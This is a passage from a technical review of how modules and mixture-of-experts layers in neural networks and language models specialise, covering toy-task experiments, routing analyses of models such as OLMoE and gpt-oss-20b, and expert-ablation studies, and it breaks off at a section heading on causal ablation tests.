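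On all three measures, specialisation stayed weak until $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5, and then rose sharply. In the 2021 experiments, which used modules of 100 neurons, the bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, at $p$ below 0.01. Even at that threshold, the modules had about 100 connections in each direction to carry one bit. The third measure, based on weight masks, began to rise substantially at a $Q$ of about 0.4, or $p$ of about 0.11, when connections between modules were about ten times as dense as at the other measures' threshold.

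Very sparse connections also reduce accuracy. In a later preprint by Béna and Goodman, networks with 25-neuron modules and the fewest connections reached around 60 per cent accuracy, only slightly above chance. The most specialised networks in this experiment were thus among the worst at the task.

### What makes the modules specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the size of the modules and the wiring. Specialisation decreased when they made the two digits more likely to be equal, since recognising one digit then helps predict the other. Replacing the digits with letters drawn from two different sets increased specialisation, because skill with one set helps less with the other and recognising both takes more capacity.

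Networks trained on separable inputs do not always develop separate modules. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels. These networks developed units that responded to a mixture of both channels, and separated the channels only when training also penalised the mutual information between two groups of units.

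Scarce resources helped modules specialise in all of Béna and Goodman's designs, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module receives only its own digit, it can learn about the other digit only through the cross-connections, so their number matters most. When both modules receive both digits, cutting connections has little effect, and module size matters most. Specialisation then appears around the size at which a single module can no longer recognise both digits.

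The output wiring had a less obvious effect. When each module had its own readout and the more confident module gave the answer, one module often ended up determining every answer. That module had to recognise both digits, while the other only supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably also a division of labour, although their measures don't detect it. Specialisation was greater when the modules shared a readout. It was also greater with a narrow layer before the output, perhaps because that layer prevents the output layer from solving the task itself.

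Specialisation also changes while the network processes a single input. In networks with separate inputs and a common readout, each module starts specialised in its own digit. If there are many connections, specialisation drops as soon as the modules begin to communicate and then stays level, or keeps falling if the images are noisy. When the digits appear at random moments, a module whose own digit has not yet appeared begins to specialise in the other one. Once both digits are visible, each module specialises in its own before the specialisation fades. Measuring only after the last step could therefore miss an earlier division of labour.

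### A learned gate against the correct gate

Béna and Goodman's networks have no gate, since both modules always run. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested gated networks on data generated from a known number of rules, $R$. In the simplest version, an input consists of two random numbers and a rule index $c$, and the target is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

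For example, rule 1 might add the numbers, while rule 2 doubles the first and subtracts the second. The input (3, 1) then gives 4 under rule 1 and 5 under rule 2. Other versions of the task suit attention and recurrent modules, and the rule can change between positions in a sequence. Mittal and colleagues always used as many modules as rules, so perfect specialisation means one module per rule.

They compared four models of roughly equal size, all of which receive both the numbers and the rule index. The first is a single network without modules. In the second, a gate weights the modules using the whole input. In the third, the gate receives only the rule index, so the two numbers cannot affect its choice, but it must still learn which module to use for which rule. The fourth has the correct gate built in, which amounts to full role labels. Given enough capacity, the earlier models can represent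 every function that the later ones can, so if the correct gate does better, the cause must be training or the limited size of the networks.

Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialisation separately. One of their collapse measures depends on $p(m)$, the average weight that the gate gives module $m$, and considers only the least-used module. One of their specialisation measures uses the mutual information $I(m;r)$ between module and rule:

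$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m), \qquad S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

Both are 0 in the ideal case. The table works them out for invented gates with four modules and four equally common rules.

| Behaviour of the gate | Collapse $C_W$ | Lack of specialisation $S_{IMI}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Each rule puts 0.7 on its own module and 0.1 on each of the others | 0 | 0.68 |
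| Two rules share a module and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every rule uses all modules equally | 0 | 1 |
| Every rule uses the same module | 1 | 1 |

The second row has no collapse and looks tidy in a heatmap of the gate's weights, yet two thirds of the possible information about the rule is missing. Another measure is the distance between the gate's weights and the one-to-one assignment of modules to rules that fits them best. It is also possible to change how common each rule is and check whether the use of the modules changes to match.

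Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The model with the correct gate performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. The ordinary gated model generally beat the single network, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the single network was sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, the advantage of the correct gate increased, and the learned gates collapsed more and specialised less. Hiding the two numbers from the gate, so that it saw only the rule index, improved performance but made specialisation only marginally better, and the gate still often failed to learn a clean assignment. Overfitting cannot explain this failure, because every training step used new data.

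The loss is a likely cause. The models compute their error from a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, as in the blended loss that Jacobs and colleagues criticised, so the modules can compensate for one another. The arithmetic task also has more than one exact solution. Each rule is a point $(\alpha_c, \beta_c)$ on a plane, and three modules whose points form a triangle around all the rules can reproduce every rule if the gate blends them in the right proportions. A network could therefore handle 32 rules perfectly with three modules and still score as collapsed and poorly specialised on the two measures, so the better performance of the correct gate is stronger evidence of a training failure than the specialisation scores are.

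The experiments used soft gates, generic training settings and no load balancing. Load balancing would probably reduce the collapse, but it might not improve specialisation. A random gate in the same comparison had no collapse but almost no specialisation.

### Different weights for the same function

A gated network comes with candidate modules. In an ordinary network, someone has to find them first, and Csordás and colleagues do this by learning a mask over the individual weights. They train a network on the whole task and freeze it. They then give each weight $i$ a score $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, initially 0.9. At each step they sample a set of weights to keep, run the reduced network on a single sub-task, and adjust the scores to lower

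$$L = L_{\text{sub-task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The second term lowers every weight's score, so only the weights that the sub-task needs keep a high score. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. It can keep or drop a weight but cannot change its value, which limits how far the mask itself can create a new function.

Masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in random, untrained networks. Béna and Goodman noted this when they used masks to measure specialisation in 2021, and they checked that masks on trained networks did substantially better. Csordás and colleagues check a mask by inverting it. If the weights a mask selects carry the sub-task, removing them should destroy performance on it and leave the other sub-tasks intact. This check works only if the sub-tasks use entirely separate weights.

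They also compare the masks for two sub-tasks, $A$ and $B$, with two measures of overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

The second measure, IoMin, matters when one sub-task needs many more weights than the other. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used 380, including all of those 100, the IoU would be only 0.26, but the IoMin would be 1.

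The first experiment tested whether different functions get different weights. A network received two two-digit numbers and a signal that selected addition or multiplication, both modulo 100. The two operations used the same input and output units, which favours shared weights. Even so, they shared weights less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the network had partly separated them. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation in a feedforward network and requested the other, the network tended to perform the operation whose weights remained. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

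The second test was the double addition from the first section, in which a recurrent network learned two adders instead of routing both pairs of numbers through one. A feedforward network that received only one pair at a time also learned two adders. Without the weights for the first pair, it scored 20 per cent on that pair and 94 per cent on the second. Without the weights for the second pair, it scored 92 per cent on the first and 21 per cent on the second. The recurrent network's results barely changed when it received the pairs one after the other and so didn't need to do both sums at once.

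Together, the two tests suggest that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the routing that reuse requires. Before one adder can process data from two sources, earlier weights must bring both into the same format, and the weights that carry the data also transform it. This seems hard for ordinary networks to learn. A gate can select an expert but doesn't convert data into a common format, so mixtures of experts may well have the same problem.

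The same difficulty appeared when one network learned a sequence of tasks. Each task used MNIST images with the pixels shuffled in a new way, so the network could learn a new first layer to undo the shuffling and reuse all the later layers. Csordás and colleagues froze the weights used for earlier tasks but let later tasks use them too. The network rarely reused the frozen weights until it ran out of free ones, except when the researchers biased the masks towards reuse.

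Scarcity led to specialisation in Béna and Goodman's study and sharing in Csordás and colleagues', but it discouraged duplicate work in both. Béna and Goodman's modules no longer both recognised the same digit, and Csordás and colleagues' network no longer learned a new copy of the same classifier for every task. Limited capacity may therefore favour separate modules when the functions differ and shared ones when the functions are the same.

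Masks also revealed divisions that do not match the rules of a task. The SCAN dataset contains commands such as "jump twice", which a network translates into a sequence of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a subset that was enough to infer all the rules. The masked networks failed on many of the remaining combinations. Some of the deleted weights must have served particular combinations of words, even though the same rules covered every combination.

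### When work moves out of the experts

In a Transformer, the experts are only one part of each layer, and attention may be able to do some of their computation. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) examined this in single-layer Transformers. One task was to add 7 to a three-digit number, one digit at a time, starting with the ones. For 593, the input is 3, 9, 5 and the answer is 0, 0, 6, 0. Each output digit requires either adding 7 in the ones position, adding 1 for a carry, or copying the digit, so the correct division of labour is known here too.

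They replaced the ordinary feedforward network with four experts, each a quarter as wide, and a gate that selected one expert per token, so the total number of parameters stayed about the same. After training, they set the output of the whole feedforward layer to zero and counted how many output digits the model still got right.

| Feedforward layer | Active width per token | Accuracy after removal (%) |
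|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) | 256 | 11.9 |
| Narrow, without experts | 64 | 23.7 |
| Four experts, one active, learned gate | 64 | 44.3 |
| Four experts, one active, frozen random gate | 64 | 49.1 |
| Four experts, two active, learned gate | 128 | 18.7 |

The dense model and the one with a learned gate and one active expert both solve the task perfectly when intact. Removing the feedforward layer leaves the dense model close to guessing, while the model with experts still gets nearly half the digits right, so attention must have learned more of the calculation in the model with experts. About 12 points of the 32-point difference come from giving each token a narrower network, and about 21 from splitting the layer into experts. Learning the gate added nothing detectable, since a gate frozen at random values had about the same effect. Accuracy varied a lot between the five training runs,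 with a standard deviation of 12.5 points for the learned gate, so the small difference between the two gates could be chance.

When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at random values and trained the rest, the model with experts reached 100 per cent, so the experts could do the task without trained attention. Joint training still put part of the work in attention.

The experts' own division of labour looks fairly clear in some runs. In the clearest, which used a gated linear unit inside each expert, the gate sent 88 per cent of the "add 7" tokens to one expert and 87 per cent of the "add 1" tokens to another. With ordinary experts, removing the main "add 7" expert lowered accuracy on that operation by 0.31 on average and on "add 1" by only 0.07, a selectivity (the second drop divided by the first) of about 0.23. But the normalised mutual information between expert and operation, which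 runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the division depends heavily on the random start. Load balancing doesn't explain the weak division in other runs, because a clean division would barely raise the balancing loss. A gate that split copying, the most common operation, between two experts and gave each of the other operations its own expert would score about 1.02, where an even load scores 1.

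Even in a good run, the expert that looks like an "add 7" module may hold only part of the function if attention has learned to do some of the addition. The expert would still be selective, and ablating it would still show that the model needs it. Detecting attention's share takes a second ablation that removes the whole expert layer.

The effect depends on whether attention can substitute for the experts. Addition modulo 113 requires nonlinear computation that attention alone cannot provide. On this task, accuracy without the feedforward layer was 7.5 per cent for the model with experts and 1.3 per cent for the model without them. On a task of counting repeated tokens, the figures were 12.0 and 11.5 per cent. Modular addition also has no discrete operations to divide up, and the gate's routing showed no relation to the structure of the input.

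### Choices for the designer

These experiments involve four choices, and each can fail in a way that a particular measurement reveals.

| Choice | Condition that favours separate modules | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Separability of the parts | The parts need different skills, and one reveals little about the other | The gate's choices are unrelated to the parts, or a probe reads every part from every module |
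| Capacity | No module can handle the whole task alone | With too much, removing either module harms all parts about equally or harms none. With too little per token, the model still works partly without the expert layer |
| Bandwidth between modules | Enough for the necessary message and little more | With too much, specialisation drops once communication starts. With too little, accuracy on the whole task falls |
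| Shared or separate inputs | Each module receives only its own part | With shared inputs, both modules learn both parts. With separate inputs, modules may learn duplicate copies of one function |

Two of these choices are unfavourable to specialisation in a mixture-of-experts language model. All the experts in a layer receive the same hidden state, as in Béna and Goodman's shared-input networks, where specialisation was weakest. The experts within a layer have no direct connections, but they add their outputs to a vector that every later layer reads in full, so the bandwidth between experts in different layers is large. Nobody can set the separability of ordinary text in advance or count its parts.

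The effect of capacity is harder to predict. Each expert has little capacity compared with what a language model has to learn, which should favour specialisation, but the same shortage could shift work to the attention layers, as it did in the addition task. Large models also use top-$k$ selection and load balancing, which the networks of Béna and Goodman and of Mittal and colleagues lacked. These might produce a clearer division of labour than in the toy networks.

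The numerical thresholds from toy tasks transfer least well to large models. The value of $Q$ at which specialisation appears differs between measures even on the same small task, and Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that the size of their effect transfers. The failure modes are more likely to transfer, because they depend on features that large models also have, such as shared inputs and components that can substitute for one another. Several diagnostic signs are harder to interpret in a large model. The experimenter has to guess the parts of the task before measuring whether the experts match them, and a poor match could mean either that the experts have not specialised or that the guess was wrong.

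## What routing patterns show in trained models

Nobody knows the correct division of labour in a trained language model, so researchers usually record which experts the gate selects and look for something that each expert's inputs have in common. Studies disagree about whether experts specialise in topics, syntax, individual words, languages, or narrow jobs such as closing a bracket. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between models and between layers, and some comes from the measurements.

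### Reading the gate

The simplest way to find specialised experts is to count how often the gate selects each one. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues take the share of tokens routed to an expert in specialised text and subtract its share in general text. An expert active on 45 per cent of tokens in mathematics problems and 10 per cent in general text scores 0.35. Most experts score close to zero and a few score much higher, so candidate specialists are easy to spot.

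Other studies compare two texts directly. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) find the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80 per cent of each text's expert use. They measure the overlap of the two sets by IoU, as Csordás and colleagues did for masks. Suppose one text divides its use among four experts as 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, and another as 45, 5, 35 and 15. The first set contains experts 1 and 2 and the second contains experts 1 and 3, so they share one expert out of three and the overlap is one third. Large sets overlap substantially by chance. If each set holds a fraction $s$ of the experts, two random sets overlap by about $s/(2-s)$, which is one third when $s$ is 0.5 and two thirds when $s$ is 0.8.

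Mutual information needs categories that the researcher has chosen beforehand. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained a small English and German model and sorted 12,000 test tokens into three categories: lexical (such as irregular word forms), grammatical (such as agreement) and syntactic (clause structure). If $r_e(t)$ is the gate's weight for expert $e$ on token $t$, and $N$ is the number of tokens, then

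$$p(e,c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in c} r_e(t), \qquad I = \sum_{e,c} p(e,c)\,\ln\frac{p(e,c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}$$

The most specialised layer scored 0.115, where a perfect division of three equally common categories would score 1.10. With the category labels shuffled, the average was 0.0003, so the result is not a sampling accident. A more demanding baseline, which few routing studies report, is a gate frozen at its untrained values. It scored 0.027, so about a quarter of the pattern appears without the gate learning anything, presumably because different kinds of token already have different hidden states.

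Researchers can also cluster tokens by their gate outputs, without choosing categories first, and then read what each cluster contains. In EMO, the clusters correspond to topics.

### Words, topics and context

Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and runs two per token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each expert was used on different parts of The Pile, a large collection of text. In the first, middle and last layers, the distribution was very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, although the researchers had expected to find experts for subjects such as biology or philosophy. The one exception was a set of synthetic mathematics problems, for which the distribution differed slightly.

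The regularities they did find looked more like syntax. The gate always sent the indentation in program code to the same experts, and often did the same with the word "self" in Python. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert in 24 to 28 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. In the first layer, the figure was close to chance. The gate in the middle of the network must therefore be influenced by something that persists from one token to the next, which could be a topic, a construction or a word split into several tokens.

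*OpenMoE* (2024) reports an even simpler pattern, in which the gate sends many tokens to a few fixed experts based on the token's identity, whatever the context. Expert use barely differed between programming languages, though it did differ between natural languages. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick dispute the claim about context. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the word "apple" in an everyday text and a programming text. The gate chose mostly the same experts for the word in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar result for a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. They suspect that OpenMoE's training was too short for context to matter.

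One word and one sentence are not much evidence, but there is good reason to expect the result, because a token's hidden state in the first layer is still close to the fixed vector for that word, and attention mixes in more context with each layer. Researchers who concentrate on early layers will therefore find more experts that specialize in particular words than those who look at the middle layers of the same model.

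Models also differ in how much their experts specialise. *OLMoE* (2024) measured specialisation by both domain and vocabulary, and later researchers usually cite it as evidence for topic experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that Mixtral shows so little specialisation because its experts began as copies of an ordinary network, but this is a guess.

Counting by topic can also miss real specialisation. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that an expert typically handles several narrow, unrelated categories. An expert might handle drug names, chess notation and Portuguese verbs, for example, and a count by broad subject would show nothing unusual. They give two reasons to expect this. First, unrelated categories rarely occur together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. Second, load balancing over small batches spreads each subject over many experts,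 as in the earlier chemistry example.

To test the idea, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of more interpretable features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with one for a single coherent domain and about 16.6 for random features.

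The result counts clearly against single-subject experts, although requiring each expert to fit one cluster is a strict test. Anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures might well fall into three of the 50 clusters, and an expert for all three would still be a medical expert. The distance from 16.6 also shows some coherence. A language model scored 0.49 when it predicted an expert's selection from descriptions built from several features, and 0.30 when it used descriptions built from the tokens associated with the expert.

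### Experts for narrow tasks

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) propose that the debate over whether experts specialize by topic or by syntax uses the wrong units. In their view, experts carry out fine-grained tasks, some of which occur in only one domain. For example, an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, works only on LaTeX, but it doesn't represent mathematics or typesetting as a whole.

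Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of program code, from small sets of neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network has a dedicated neuron for the concept, and if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across them. Across 12 models, classifiers did better with a single neuron from an expert than with one from an ordinary feed-forward network, and the advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion.

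Some of this advantage may come from the procedure. Herbst and colleagues report the best expert in the best layer for each concept. In OLMoE, that is the best of 1,024 experts, while an ordinary model has only one network per layer. They also test each expert only on tokens that the gate sent to it. This is a reasonable way to study an expert, but it means the gate has already partly sorted the tokens before the test.

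They then labelled whole experts. For each one, they collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest and asked a language model to describe in a sentence what the expert does. In a second run, the model had to use that description to pick out passages in which the expert was active. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. The labels include chemical suffixes such as "-ine", the continuation after "and" or "or", patent language, and the administrative divisions of Iran.

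To connect the labels with the model's output, the researchers wrote sentences in which a labelled expert ought to promote a particular next word. They then computed the expert's direct contribution to that word's score, for 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert the gate selects is among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80 per cent of the time, which is less than the 87.5 per cent expected of an evenly used expert. The support for the labels is that the gate usually selected these experts on the matching sentences, and that some were the largest contributor.

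Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they did not remove anything from the model. Direct contribution excludes an expert's effects through later layers, and it can't show whether another expert would have supplied the same word.

In their last measurement, Herbst and colleagues group the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and compute how far each expert's inputs and outputs depart from the layer average over those clusters. In OLMoE's late layers, the words that experts promote depart sharply from the average, most of all with 5,000 clusters. They take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Finer clusters tend to raise this kind of score for any expert, because merging two clusters can only hide a difference. The large size of the gap between coarse and fine clusters is therefore better evidence than the fact that fine clusters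 score higher.

### Languages

The clearest routing patterns are differences between languages, partly because the same content exists in many languages. Bandarkar and colleagues ran translations of the same passages through four open models. For each passage, they averaged the gate's weights over all tokens and measured how far that average diverged from the English version's.

In languages that a model handles well, routing diverges from English strongly in the first layers, little in the middle and strongly again at the end. The gate evidently uses language-specific experts to read and produce text, and shared experts in between. For Bambara, which none of the models can handle, the divergence stays high throughout. Within OLMoE, the correlation between middle-layer divergence and reading comprehension is between −0.80 and −0.95. In the other models, it is also negative but weaker. Chen,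 Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, also found that models rely on shared experts for widely used languages. For languages with little training data, the models rely more on language-specific experts and perform worse.

Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for experts that the gate selects much more often for mathematics or medicine than for general text, and for experts that it selects much more often for some non-English language. With a threshold of 0.3 on the difference in use, no expert in any of the four models was in both groups. This test covers only experts with strong preferences, so experts with weaker preferences could still serve both purposes.

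They also raised the gate's scores for the middle-layer experts that it uses for mathematics in English while a model solved school mathematics problems in ten languages other than English. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3-30B, from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9 to 71.5 in gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy in English fell slightly in all three. Steering layers just outside the middle region made the models worse, as did many other variants they tried. The gains are small, but because they come from changing the routing and observing the result, they show, as counts alone cannot, that these experts help with mathematics in several languages. The experiment did not test whether other abilities need the same experts.

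### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think that researchers have been looking for an explanation in the wrong place. Their argument starts from the fact that the gate only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $P$. For two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, the difference between their expert scores is $P(h_i - h_j)$. If $\Pi$ projects onto the few directions in which hidden states vary most, then

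$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

The second term is small if hidden states hardly vary in the remaining directions. Two tokens whose hidden states are close in the main directions must then get similar scores, so they usually go to the same experts. Texts on different subjects tend to have different hidden states, which would explain why they use different experts. Results from five models fit this account, for pairs of tokens and for pairs of whole passages.

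Tokens with similar expert scores do not always have similar hidden states. Suppose a gate with two experts gives them scores of $a$ and $-a$ for a hidden state $(a, b)$. The states (1, 0) and (1, 5) are far apart but get the same scores, because the scores don't depend on the second number. In the five models too, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the inequality and the measurements support only sufficiency.

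The inequality holds for any matrix $P$, including a random one, so it cannot determine which differences between tokens the gate will respond to. Those depend on training, and in Gopinath and colleagues' model the trained gate carried about four times as much information about word categories as the untrained one. Training also shapes the hidden states and the experts together, so the geometry is better seen as the form specialisation takes than as an alternative to it.

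A second proposition is that, to balance load, the gate has to give every expert the same score for what a layer's hidden states have in common. Suppose each hidden state is a common part $\mu$ plus a token-specific part. If $P\mu$ gives expert 1 a score of 2 and the others 0, while the token-specific parts change scores by at most 0.5, expert 1 wins every time. Making $P\mu$ equal for all experts removes this advantage, since adding the same constant to every score does not change which expert wins. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observe this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, where hidden states become more alike with depth but what they share has less and less effect on routing. They do not find it in Trinity Mini, which has no balancing loss, but that model's hidden states also do not become more alike with depth, so its gate may have had less to suppress.

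One experiment limits what can be inferred from a routing pattern. Three MoE models processed solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 mathematics competition problems. Two solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model. This comparison is more informative than the 60 per cent figure, because random sets that each held three quarters of the experts would overlap by the same amount. All the texts were mathematics, so the result is compatible with a coarser division between mathematics and other subjects, which the same study found.

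The routing of a prompt is also a poor guide to the routing of the answer. One model routed paired prompts to nearly the same experts. Once it began writing its answers, expert use diverged for some pairs but not others, and nothing in the prompts' routing indicated which pairs would diverge.

In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their use on a single paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially on text that the model generated in reply. A researcher who tested the ablation only on prompts would have concluded that the other 20 experts in each layer were nearly useless.

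### When routing settles

Routing takes shape early in training. *OLMoE* measures this as router saturation, the share of an intermediate model's expert choices that match the final model's choices for the same tokens:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{K}_i^{(t)} \cap \mathcal{K}_i^{(T)}|}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{K}_i^{(t)}$ is the set of $k$ experts that the gate selects for token $i$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the end of training. With eight of 64 experts active, random selection would give a saturation of 12.5 per cent. After 40 per cent of pretraining, saturation had reached up to about 80 per cent. The experts can keep changing after that, so their functions may not be final even when the assignment of tokens is stable.

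The order of the training data also affects specialisation. Gopinath and colleagues trained one model on English first and introduced German gradually, and trained another on a mixture from the start. The mixed model showed much more specialisation by word category, with mutual information of 0.260 compared with 0.115, although the two models predicted text about equally well. When they repeated the training from a different random start, the mixed model's specialisation was again concentrated in one language, but a different one. A pattern in one model may therefore be an accident of its training run.

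In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, ten times each from different random starts. The training objective used no object categories and only required the network to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph as a pair. Every configuration produced the same main division, with some experts for animals and organic shapes and others for artificial objects.

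### What an expert receives and what it responds to

Tangtartharakul and Storrs also tested whether the gate sends each expert the images that expert responds to most. They bypassed the gate, passed every image through every expert, and measured the size of each expert's output. They then predicted both the gate's score and the output size from 66 properties that people use to judge how similar objects are. The table gives the strongest property for each expert in a four-expert network, with the proportion of variance that all 66 properties together explained.

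| Expert | Strongest property for the gate | Variance explained | Strongest property for the expert's output | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | House or furnishing | 0.48 | Electronics or technology | 0.14 |
| 1 | Animal | 0.53 | Fine-grained pattern | 0.13 |
| 2 | House or furnishing | 0.54 | Transport or movement | 0.20 |
| 3 | Animal | 0.42 | Animal | 0.14 |

Expert 1 received images of animals but responded most strongly to fine patterns. In another case, an expert that seemed to respond most strongly to deer was responding to the grainy textures in the deer photographs. The gate's scores and the size of the experts' responses were not linearly related for any expert.

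The low figures in the last column mean that these properties leave most of an expert's response unexplained. Many of the images were also ones that the gate would never have sent to that expert, so a strong response to them does not affect the network's behavior. More relevant to modularity, the experts kept much of the same ability even though the gate divided the images among them. All four could tell the object categories apart about equally well, including categories that the gate mostly sends to other experts.

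In language models, an expert's activity also varies by domain in ways that the gate does not control. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that domains use largely different neurons even within the experts they share, and that the difference is greatest among the most important neurons. The gate's weight alone cannot explain this, because it scales a whole expert up or down for a given token and so would leave the expert's neurons ranked in the same order for every domain. The finding fits Lasy and colleagues' account of experts with several unrelated functions, and it complicates ablation, since deleting such an expert removes all its functions at once.

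### From use to importance

Developers who want to shrink a model often remove the experts with the lowest scores on some routing statistic. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict how much the model depends on an expert. They used four statistics: how often the gate selects an expert, its average gate weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. They tested each statistic at five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

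For each combination, they took 200 token positions. At each position, they removed the highest-ranked of the experts the gate had selected and recorded the rise in loss, then did the same with the lowest-ranked. If the statistic tracks importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more. They report Cohen's $d$, the average difference between the two rises divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Every value was below 0.23, and none passed both of their significance tests after correction for the number of comparisons.

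As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the gate's weight for the particular token. This produced one effect, in OLMoE's last layer ($d = 0.231$, $p = 0.0013$). They conclude that their method can detect a real effect and that averages over a whole corpus do not produce one.

The contrast is weaker than this suggests. They treat a result as noise if it passes only one of the two significance tests, and the control result passes the first but not the second, where its $p$ of 0.019 misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. They rejected a very similar result for one of the corpus statistics in Qwen's last layer ($d = 0.222$) for the same reason. Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, including 14 of the 15 for activation size. The 60 tests are not independent, but a weak real relationship would produce a similar pattern. The data do show that none of these statistics predicts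 well which of the selected experts matters for a given token.

Redundancy is the likely reason. In the OLMoE experiment from the first section, Engmann and colleagues removed the selected experts one after another, starting with the one with the highest gate weight, in six of the 16 layers. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats, for three of those layers (numbering starts at 0, so layer 15 is the last).

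| Experts removed (of 8 selected) | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, almost any choice of expert to prune is harmless, so a good ranking of experts gives nearly the same result as a random one. A developer who prunes these layers by a routing statistic may therefore wrongly credit the statistic for the success.

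"Redundancy" here could mean that the experts duplicate one another, so that the one left over does the work of all eight. It could also mean that the layer contributes little to most tokens, because the hidden state passes through it unchanged apart from what the experts add. Removing one OLMoE expert changes the layer's output about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first, which suggests that small contributions explain part of the tolerance in early layers. They can't fully explain it, because contributions in Qwen grow by a similar factor without a comparable link between gate weight and importance in the last layer.

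The averages also hide a minority of tokens for which the experts matter a great deal. Even in layer 15, removing seven experts raises the median loss by less than 0.02 nats, but for the worst-affected 5 per cent of tokens the rise is at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct next token to a fourteenth or less. An expert that specialised in a rare construction would produce the same pattern, because removing it would do serious harm only where that construction occurs.

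These experiments remove experts at one token position in one layer and leave the rest of the model intact, so they can understate the importance of experts that compensate for one another's removal, including experts in different layers. The results therefore do not conflict with those of Salomone and colleagues, who found a large rise in loss on Arabic text when they masked a whole family of experts in Command A+.

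## Testing by ablation whether experts are causally separate

Causal separation is a claim about a whole module and several functions, so a test has to disable a group of experts throughout the network and measure the damage to every function of interest. Salomone and colleagues did this with Command A+ in June 2026 and took most of the necessary precautions.

### From routing records to a verdict

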